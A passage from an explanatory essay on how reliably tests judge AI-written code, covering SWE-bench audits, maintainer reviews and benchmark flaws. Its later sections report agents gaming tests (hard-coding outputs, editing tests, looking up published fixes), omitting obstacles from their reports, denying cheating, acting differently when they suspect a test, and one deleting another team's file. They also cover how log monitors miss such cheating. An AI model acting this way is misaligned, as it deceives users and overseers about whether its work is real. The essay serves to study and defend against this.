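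| A model from another family read them | 74.31% | 1.97 | 175 | 118 |
| Generated tests | 75.03% | 2.70 | 80 | 2 |
| A model from the same family read them | 75.83% | 3.50 | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 8.14 | 235 | 0 |
| A perfect choice | 84.07% | 11.74 | 339 | 0 |

The gain is the number of answers fixed minus the number spoiled, divided by 2,888. Hu breaks it down further:

gain = *R* × *q* − *C* × *h*

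*R* is the share of cases where the first program is wrong, another is correct, and the method has usable evidence. *q* is how often the method then picks a correct one. *C* is the share where the first program is correct and the method has usable evidence, and *h* is how often it then switches to a wrong one. No method can improve the score if *R* is zero. On HumanEval+, only four to six of the 164 problems had a wrong first program and a correct alternative, so even perfect tests could have raised the score only slightly.

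Both kinds of test ran in the same way, so the difference between 8.14 and 2.70 points comes from the tests. The public tests correctly classified 93.0% of programs as right or wrong, and the generated tests 53.1%. If the other four programs in each set were correct as often as the first, about 72% of all the programs were correct, and accepting every program would have been more accurate than using the generated tests.

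Hu also gives the correlation between the tests' verdicts and whether the programs were actually correct, which is 0.825 for public tests and 0.248 for generated ones (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). Together with the 72%, these figures imply that the public tests accepted nearly every correct program and about a quarter of the wrong ones. The generated tests accepted only about 41% of the correct programs and about 14% of the wrong ones.

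On these figures, about 88% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were correct, compared with 72% overall. But about 64% of the programs that failed were also correct. Some of those failures may reflect missing tests, since the model produced no tests in 23% of cases. Even so, a model that revised its code whenever its own tests failed would often be changing correct code to satisfy a faulty test.

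Hu's system mostly avoided this harm because it kept the first program when none passed the generated tests, which happened in about 64% of cases. This fallback is why it replaced only two right answers with wrong ones, and also why it fixed so few wrong answers. A repair loop that keeps going until the tests pass has no such fallback. Hu studied only the choice among finished programs, so how much damage such a loop does remains an open question.

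Before the experiment, Hu predicted that generated tests would beat a model that only reads the programs. The tests did slightly worse than a model from the same family that read the programs, although the difference was within the margin of error. Reading fixed more than twice as many wrong answers as the tests did but broke 98 correct ones, so generated tests could still be the better choice where breaking a correct program is especially harmful.

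The result for public tests is probably a best case, because Hu checked only 50 of the 1,055 problems for overlap between public and official tests, and ordinary users rarely attach worked examples to a request. But the result agrees with *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), which argues that the source of a test's expected values matters more than the number of tests or the method of searching for a solution. Two or three correct input-output pairs from a user may improve the answer more than a hundred written by a model.

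### Judging several patches for one issue

Tests for real projects are harder to write. In *REAgent* (2026), only 13% of the tests that models wrote directly from a bug report were correct. A test for the bug counted as correct if it failed before the reference patch and passed after it, and a test of existing behaviour counted if it passed both before and after. A more elaborate method raised the share of correct tests to between 23% and 46%. These tests helped the system fix more issues, even though most were still incorrect.

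Requiring tests to pass with the reference patch is still a lenient standard, because there are usually many ways to fix a bug. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 issues, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per issue. Twelve agents each wrote a set of tests for every issue. The researchers ran each set on the buggy code, the reference patch and all the other patches.

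Tests from GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the buggy code and passed with the reference patch for 59.3% of issues. They rejected 88.6% of incorrect patches, the highest rate of any agent, but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9% of incorrect patches and accepted 66.8% of correct ones. As on LiveCodeBench, the more common error was failing to accept correct code. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests gave the right result on everything, including every patch, for just 9.2% of issues, the best result of any agent.

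The 9.2% is low partly because the measure is strict. A set of tests has to judge about 133 patches without a single error. Even a set that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would manage this for only about a quarter of issues. Lu and colleagues had also removed issues that were easy for test-writing agents. The acceptance and rejection rates better indicate how the tests would perform as a filter.

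One of their cases shows both errors in a single set of tests. Caddy, a web server, failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the buggy version and passed with the reference patch. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, although neither the issue nor the official tests do, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue doesn't mention order either, so the official tests were arguably too strict. Lu and colleagues treat the official verdict as correct, although official tests also accept some incorrect patches.

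A test is less likely to reject a correct fix if it checks behaviour that a user could observe. In Redis, a database, scripts sometimes turned large numbers into scientific notation, which a later command couldn't read. One correct patch changed the scripting code, and another changed a number-conversion library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value accepts both, but a test that looks for a call to a particular helper function would reject one.

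Lu and colleagues also trained a model on examples of test writing, and its average success at repair on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. Most of this gain may come from the extra training rather than from better judgement of patches. With equal amounts of added data, examples chosen by how well their tests evaluated many patches led to scores only 0.2 to 1.0 points higher on three benchmarks than examples chosen using the reference patch alone.

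### Correct answers that exact matching rejects

A test with a correct expected output can still reject correct code if it compares the code's output to it too strictly. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so an invoice total can fail a test that checks for exactly 0.3. Other problems, such as "print any shortest route", have several right answers, and a test that compares the output to only one of them can reject the others.

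In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort 34,757 Python problems by whether matching the expected output text exactly was enough to check a solution. Exact matching was inadequate for 14.57% of them, mostly because several outputs were valid and otherwise because small rounding differences were acceptable. It rejected 59.01% of the known correct solutions to these problems. Across the whole collection, it rejected a correct solution for about one problem in twelve.

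ScaleBox has a model write a custom judge for each such problem. The judge is a small program that reads the input, the reference output and the new answer. For the route problem, it could check that the route exists and is as short as the reference route. ScaleBox tries exact matching first and runs the judge only if that fails. Before using a judge, it confirms that the judge accepts a known correct solution and rejects an empty or known wrong one.

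The researchers compared these judges with human-written ones on 27 hard problems. The judges accepted 90–96% of correct solutions and rejected 84–89% of incorrect ones, depending on which model wrote them. Custom judges therefore remove most of the false alarms, but they accept some wrong answers that exact matching would have rejected.

The choice between exact matching and custom judges also affects models trained on sandbox results. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding it for code that passed. On 1,200 problems whose reference solutions failed exact matching, training with exact matching raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 25.1% to 27.2%, while training with custom judges raised it to 33.2%. On the full set of 26,000 problems, only about a tenth of which needed a judge, the advantage of custom judges was only one to two points on two test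 sets of 279 and 170 problems. That is about three problems on each test set, so the smaller experiment is much stronger evidence that false alarms make training less effective.

### Inside one working loop

Benchmarks record whether the final code was right but usually not the steps that led to it. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) follows the development of Extractor, a 21,000-line Python tool for reconstructing the data formats inside Apple software. Claude models wrote all of its code and all 1,467 tests over several weeks. The project's history contains only the versions that Claude committed (saved as finished changes), so Leith searched the session transcripts for mistakes that Claude had fixed before committing.

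A program searched for a failed test run, followed by an edit and then a successful run of an overlapping set of tests. This pattern also matched cases where Claude broke the code on purpose to confirm that a test would fail, then restored it. A model read each episode and labelled it as either a deliberate break or a real error. A person then checked every episode labelled a real error and corrected two of the labels.

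Claude wrote code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3%) it made an error that it fixed before committing. Four of these errors were in the program's own logic and eight were in new tests. In the other three cases, Claude had changed the code correctly but hadn't updated a test or script that depended on it. The code under test was therefore fine in 11 of the 15 cases, and those failures were false alarms. Claude evidently worked out whether the fault was in the code under test or elsewhere often enough to keep going, which a simple loop that always edits the code could not do.

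Results from one codebase are enough to show that such a loop catches real errors in ordinary work and that a test can easily fail because the test itself is wrong, but not how often either happens elsewhere. Extractor has one user, one family of models and an unusual subject, and some transcripts were lost because the software deletes them after 30 days. Even if the 105 occasions were a random sample of this project's work, the error rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 22%. The count also leaves out every mistake that the tests missed, including any misunderstanding that Claude had written into both the code and its tests. Leith had no version of Extractor built without running the tests, so the study can't measure how much worse the tool would have been.

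## Audits of solutions that passed their tests

In most of the experiments so far, code counted as correct if it passed a benchmark's official tests. Several teams have since checked how reliable those tests are. Much of this work concerns SWE-bench, partly because its leaderboard publishes the agents' patches, so anyone can regrade them.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

For each task, SWE-bench provides a container image with the project installed as it was before the human fix. The agent receives the issue text and the code, and writes a patch without seeing the tests used to grade it. The grader then applies the patch in the container, where it must pass all the tests that reveal the issue (*fail-to-pass* tests) and all the tests of existing behaviour (*pass-to-pass* tests).

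The project's developers wrote most of the fail-to-pass tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests can be unreliable for checking other fixes. Suppose the issue is that monthly invoice totals mix up different years, and the developers' test looks up the total for "2025-01". An agent that labels the same month "Jan 2025" has fixed the problem but fails the test. The tests can also miss mistakes that the developers' fix didn't contain.

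### Adding tests that expose wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran patches that had already passed. GPT-5 did most of the work, in two stages.

The first stage adds tests for code that the original tests miss. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any requirements in the new tests that only the reference patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program finds the nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

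A test can run a faulty line without detecting that the result is wrong, so the second stage starts from wrong answers. The model writes up to two patches per task that contain a subtle error but still pass the original tests. For example, one issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, was a request to make a file reader ignore capitalisation. These files mark missing values with "NO". The reference patch accepts any capitalisation, while the wrong patch accepts only "NO" and "no". It passed because the tests didn't include "No". Three models then vote on whether each patch behaves differently from the reference patch. If it does and still passes, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it. If it behaves the same but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

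The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. All had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the model's initial batch of extra tests accounted for 10.3 of those points. The search for missed lines added one more point to the drop, and the deliberately wrong patches added about three.

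Some of the rejected patches were plainly wrong. In the administration pages of Django, a web framework, a "Save as new" button creates a new record, so it should appear for users who may add records. One agent's patch showed it only to users who could both add and change records. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them. Other cases are more debatable. For another Django issue, 25 patches passed a database password to a second program without first converting it to text. They work for a password like "secret", the only kind in the original test, but fail if someone entered the password as a number. This is a real fault, but the issue didn't mention numeric passwords and many users would never encounter it.

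### Are the stronger tests too strict?

The new tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 where a new test required some detail of the reference patch. For example, one task was to fix a crash in pytest, a testing tool, when it displayed binary data. The reference patch shortened the display to 42 characters, and a new test required this limit even though the issue did not specify a length. The researchers corrected these tests, and the count of 2,184 comes from the corrected versions.

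They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. But Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, which is weak evidence of how many correct patches the tests reject. A faulty test might reject dozens of correct patches or none.

Without the 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original 11,041. The other 501 rejections come from those tasks, even after their tests were corrected. Since there were 30 agents, at most 1,590 patches can have passed on those tasks, so the corrected tests reject at least 32% of them, compared with at most 18% on the remaining tasks. The 53 tasks may be easier to get wrong, but some of the corrected tests may still be too strict. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and attributed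 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. This suggests that most rejections reflect real faults, but the researchers had no category for correct patches. About 15% is the safer estimate of the share of false passes, and even that depends on the new tests being fair.

### Earlier estimates

Earlier audits found fewer false passes:

| Check | Passing patches checked | Patches that then failed |
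|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| All of the developers' tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| SWE-ABS, without the 53 tasks | 11,041 | 1,683 (15.2%) |
| SWE-ABS, with corrected tests | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

Some of the same researchers built UTBoost before SWE-ABS. Both tools graded the same patches, so the difference between 1% and 20% comes entirely from the tests they added. An audit may find few errors only because its tests missed them.

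*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, 2025) audits 877 patches from three agents. The patches had passed SWE-bench's tests, but SWE-bench runs only a selection of each project's tests, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed when the audit ran the full set. The audit also found generated inputs on which 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the reference patch.

A patch can produce a different result from the reference patch and still be correct. When people inspected 77 of the 260 patches, they judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%. Wu and colleagues note that the intended result for an input may be unclear, or that the reference patch may have introduced a behaviour by accident. More testing can't settle whether a patch is right in such cases,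 because nobody has specified what it should do.

### What maintainers would merge

One way around this problem is to ask a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The automated grader had accepted 265 of them, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without being told who or what had written it.

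Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR treats this rate as the best score anyone could expect and divides the AI models' merge rates by it.

Merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These two figures imply that the grader accepted roughly 58% of the models' attempts and the maintainers roughly 23%. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

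METR's margin of error for the adjusted gap leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied a lot by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, whose standards may explain some of this variation.

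A rejected patch is not always a false pass. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for instance, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). Only the first two reasons concern whether the code works, but the 24-point gap includes all three. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 4 Opus produced barely more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

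The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so minor objections explain about a third of the gap. The rest includes patches that needed substantial work, though possibly on style.

METR doesn't claim that the gap shows a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, while human developers usually revise their patches after feedback. Better prompts might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers judged the patches mostly by reading them, because they had no working continuous integration (the automated tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change), although METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. They may have recognised some of the human patches,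 but METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better. A hypothetical merge decision also can't show how the code would hold up after months of use.

### Correct patches that fail

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the automated grader. To check this, METR had them review 31 such patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for one issue. This is weak evidence that the grader rarely fails valid patches, because METR didn't choose the patches at random and, with so few issues, the true share of issues with a valid patch could be as high as 19%.

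Other audits suggest that false alarms are common, at least on the tasks that strong agents fail. Before dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a patch that uses any other name fails. In another, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

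OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered all 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each issue and its tests, and flagged a task if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. On a set of tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

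They then had Claude loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. Some of these patches are surely wrong, since looser tests also let more faulty code through. To estimate this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. In four of the five tasks that produced most of these passes, the patches they inspected still missed a related case that the issue covered. The 61% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 failures that were false alarms.

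METR's result may be so different because of its models as well as its small sample. The 30 top agents solved 88% of the unflagged tasks on average but only 31% of the flagged ones, so almost two thirds of their failures were on flagged tasks. Weaker models make more mistakes, and most of their failures probably reflect real errors. As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes but the flawed tests stay the same, so false alarms make up a growing share of failures.

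### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to avoid these problems. Its tasks are longer, and each adds written requirements to the issue text. But in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company stopped recommending it.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

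Some defects made correct solutions fail, either because tests required a particular implementation or because descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour or left out a requirement that the tests enforced. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass. Such weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, but in only 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Weak tests may be harder to spot because they leave no failure to investigate.

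The best score on the benchmark at the time was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The lower count of broken tasks leaves 531 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated detail, reproduced the original fix from its training data or gamed the grader.

The benchmark's makers later carried out their own review. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89:

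| Main defect | Tasks | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | False alarms |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | False alarms |
| The tests miss part of the change | 34 | False passes |
| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | The task is too easy |
| The grading setup or container is faulty | 247 | Mostly false alarms |
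| Other | 21 | Unclear |

More than half of these changes concerned the grading setup or the container. The top three rows, which cover mistakes in the tests and instructions, add up to 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. One task with weak tests came from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task was to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests covered only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

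Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, checked the tests for 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, using an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct. The tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The sample is small and Datacurve has an interest in the result, but the other audits also found that rejection of correct solutions is a serious problem on this benchmark.

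### Errors that cancel out in the score

False passes raise an agent's score and false alarms lower it, so a benchmark can give a reasonable score while misjudging many individual patches. On SWE-bench Verified, the average top-30 agent passed 368 of the 500 tasks. The SWE-ABS tests would remove 73 of those passes, and Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add about 44. The agent's score would fall only from 74% to 68%, but about 117 of its 500 results would change. The errors partly cancel out in the score, but that is little help to a user who receives a single patch. These figures are rough, because the two studies may not have used exactly the same 30 agents and both probably overstate the errors they looked for.

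### The same container, a different verdict

Differences between environments can't explain these reversals. SWE-ABS changed the tests but not the patches. Aggarwal and Hu ran their loosened tests in each task's official container and reran the original tests there, so that a failure they could not reproduce would not count as a false alarm. The Django patch that hid the "Save as new" button would still have passed in a sandbox that matched production perfectly, because no original test used the kind of user that would have revealed the bug.

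When a task's instructions omit a detail that the tests check, clarifying them can help in a way that a better sandbox can't. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a tool that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected "Sample", but the instructions left out the need to drop the ".app" ending, and agents reported "Sample.app". Dan and colleagues added that detail to the instructions and left the test unchanged. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had defeated every agent setup before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The grader had also improved and some of the systems were newer, so the added details may not explain all of the gain.

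## Agents that game the tests or notice them

The first invoice function, which merged January 2025 with January 2026, was an honest mistake. The model tried to total the invoices by month and got it wrong. An agent can also write code whose only purpose is to pass. This version satisfies the same test:

```python
def monthly_totals(invoices):
    return {"2025-01": 100, "2026-01": 50}
```

The code ignores its input and returns the two totals that the test requires. Researchers use the term *reward hacking*, or cheating, for satisfying the check without doing the task. Editing the test is another form of it. Weak tests also let honest mistakes through, as the audits of SWE-bench found, but they catch some of them because honest mistakes aren't designed to pass the test. They have almost no chance of catching code that an agent wrote specifically to pass them.

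Gaming therefore makes a pass less informative. In the earlier example, the tests accepted 30% of wrong programs, so 100 attempts at the easier task produced 60 correct and 12 wrong programs that passed. If the agent had gamed the tests in half of its 40 wrong attempts, 26 wrong programs would have passed. Correct programs would then have made up 70% of passes instead of 83%, and about 15% instead of 27% on the harder task.

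### Tests that no honest solution should pass

It is hard to tell from finished code what an agent intended, so researchers need tasks on which honest and gamed attempts get different results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by breaking the tests in existing benchmarks. The "one-off" version changed one expected value, so that a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The "conflicting" version added an assertion that contradicts an existing one. Agents were told not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test disagreed with the written description. An honest agent should score zero, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

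The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard competition problems, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. GPT-5, the most capable of the eight models tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

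I don't think every pass on a one-off task is clearly cheating, since an agent might sincerely take the test as better evidence of what the user wants than the instructions. One task asked for a fix to make Django stop using two outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and explained that it was preserving backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model was inventing an excuse or had misunderstood the task.

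The conflicting version mostly rules this out, because sensible code can rarely satisfy two contradictory assertions. One exception is a published example that requires an error message to match both "random_attr" and "prop", which a helpful message could easily do. I still trust GPT-5's 54% more than its 76%.

Neither figure estimates how many passes are gamed in ordinary work, because an honest solution can usually pass there. But some tests are broken, as some were in SWE-Bench Pro.

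### Rates for current models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering newer models and more ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ greatly between models from the same developer.

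Gray Swan's definition covers gaming tests, but also bad behaviour that has little to do with whether a test result is trustworthy. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The rates are also imprecise. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and its margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A user whose work resembled that one scenario would face a risk much higher than 0.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

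Human reviewers and AI judges can both be wrong about which runs count as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts and using software to detect when an agent takes one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead had an AI monitor read each agent's full record of reasoning and actions. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

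The only figures available for everyday use are counts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving, of which 217 are labelled as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. These counts can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

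Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Each agent received a problem from ImpossibleBench with a faulty test. The rules forbade special-casing the test inputs and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

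Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, with the record still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence. Many repair loops also accept code that passes the visible tests, so their instructions may encourage gaming even when only one agent is working.

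Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer was added, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This is probably because the rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

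It is less clear whether the habit of cheating lasts. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

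About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the automatic checker. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, and other agents found the fraudulent ones there while looking for good techniques. The group soon had accepted "proofs" of all 34 remaining problems.

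### Looking up a published fix

Agents can also pass tests by looking up the answer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found agents doing this, and also gaming the grader, in the logs of its own agent evaluations. Benchmarks built from old bugs are especially vulnerable to lookup because the fixes are already public.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a study by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. The agent had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the project's saved history in 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix.

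Cursor then reran the benchmark with a stricter *harness* (the software that runs the agent and grades its work) that removed the project's history and blocked internet access except for downloading dependencies. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost up to 9.1 points and GPT-5.5 up to 3.4.

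The 14-point drop for Opus 4.8 roughly measures how many tasks it passed only because it could look things up, not how often it looked up the answer. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved fix, it passed about 55% of all tasks that way, and on these numbers it could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without the fix. The measure is approximate because the strict harness also blocked documentation that a developer would let an agent read, and because the size of the drop depends on the prompt.

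Whether retrieving a published fix is cheating depends on what the score is for. A retrieved fix is usually sound code, unlike the invoice function with fixed totals, and a user whose bug already has a published fix would probably want the agent to find it. But most bugs in a company's private code have no published fix. For those, the score from the stricter sandbox probably predicts the agent's performance better, even though that sandbox is less like the environment the agent will work in.

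### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent can also pass its tests without gaming them and then give a misleading account of what it checked. Suppose the invoice function needs a file of exchange rates that is missing from the sandbox. The agent makes up some rates, gets the tests to pass and reports that the work is finished. The function may be correct, but it has never run with real rates, and the user doesn't know that.

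OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. A developer who uses the same models in another tool would presumably need to add similar instructions.

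Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. It is safer for the surrounding software to record which checks ran, as Munin does with its labels.

### When an agent suspects a test

If an agent acts differently when it suspects a test, its behavior in the sandbox is weaker evidence of how it will behave in production. OpenAI found more signs of this *evaluation awareness* in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to the system card (the model's safety report) quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, 0.8%, which could partly reflect caution under observation, though I know of no evidence that it does. Awareness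 can also make behavior worse. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a tool called jq, but the sandbox contained a later version in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the fix. A difference between sandbox and production had revealed the test, so a more realistic sandbox might reduce this problem as well.

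### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to keep some tests where the agent can't read them, as the software company StrongDM does with its test scenarios. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks because they had lost useful feedback. A developer can avoid some of that loss by showing the agent some tests and hiding others. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Those tests have to be kept where the agent can't find them. Cursor's auditor found an agent that had come across a benchmark's hidden tests on a public website. The tests also have to be right, or correct code will fail them.

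An independent rerun puts only the agent's code in a fresh sandbox and runs the original tests on it. The result then doesn't depend on changes to the tests or on leftover files that made the first run succeed. Zhong and colleagues similarly restored the original tests before scoring. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't catch code that checks for the test's input, which passes every time.

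Reading the logs can reveal cheating that a rerun misses. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in records of successful runs. The models caught 86–89% of it on competition problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. They missed the Django patch, for example, because the monitor accepted the explanation about backward compatibility. The monitors were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the agents they monitor have improved too.

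Changing the agent's instructions can reduce gaming before it happens. Zhong and colleagues measured several such changes on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Competition problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
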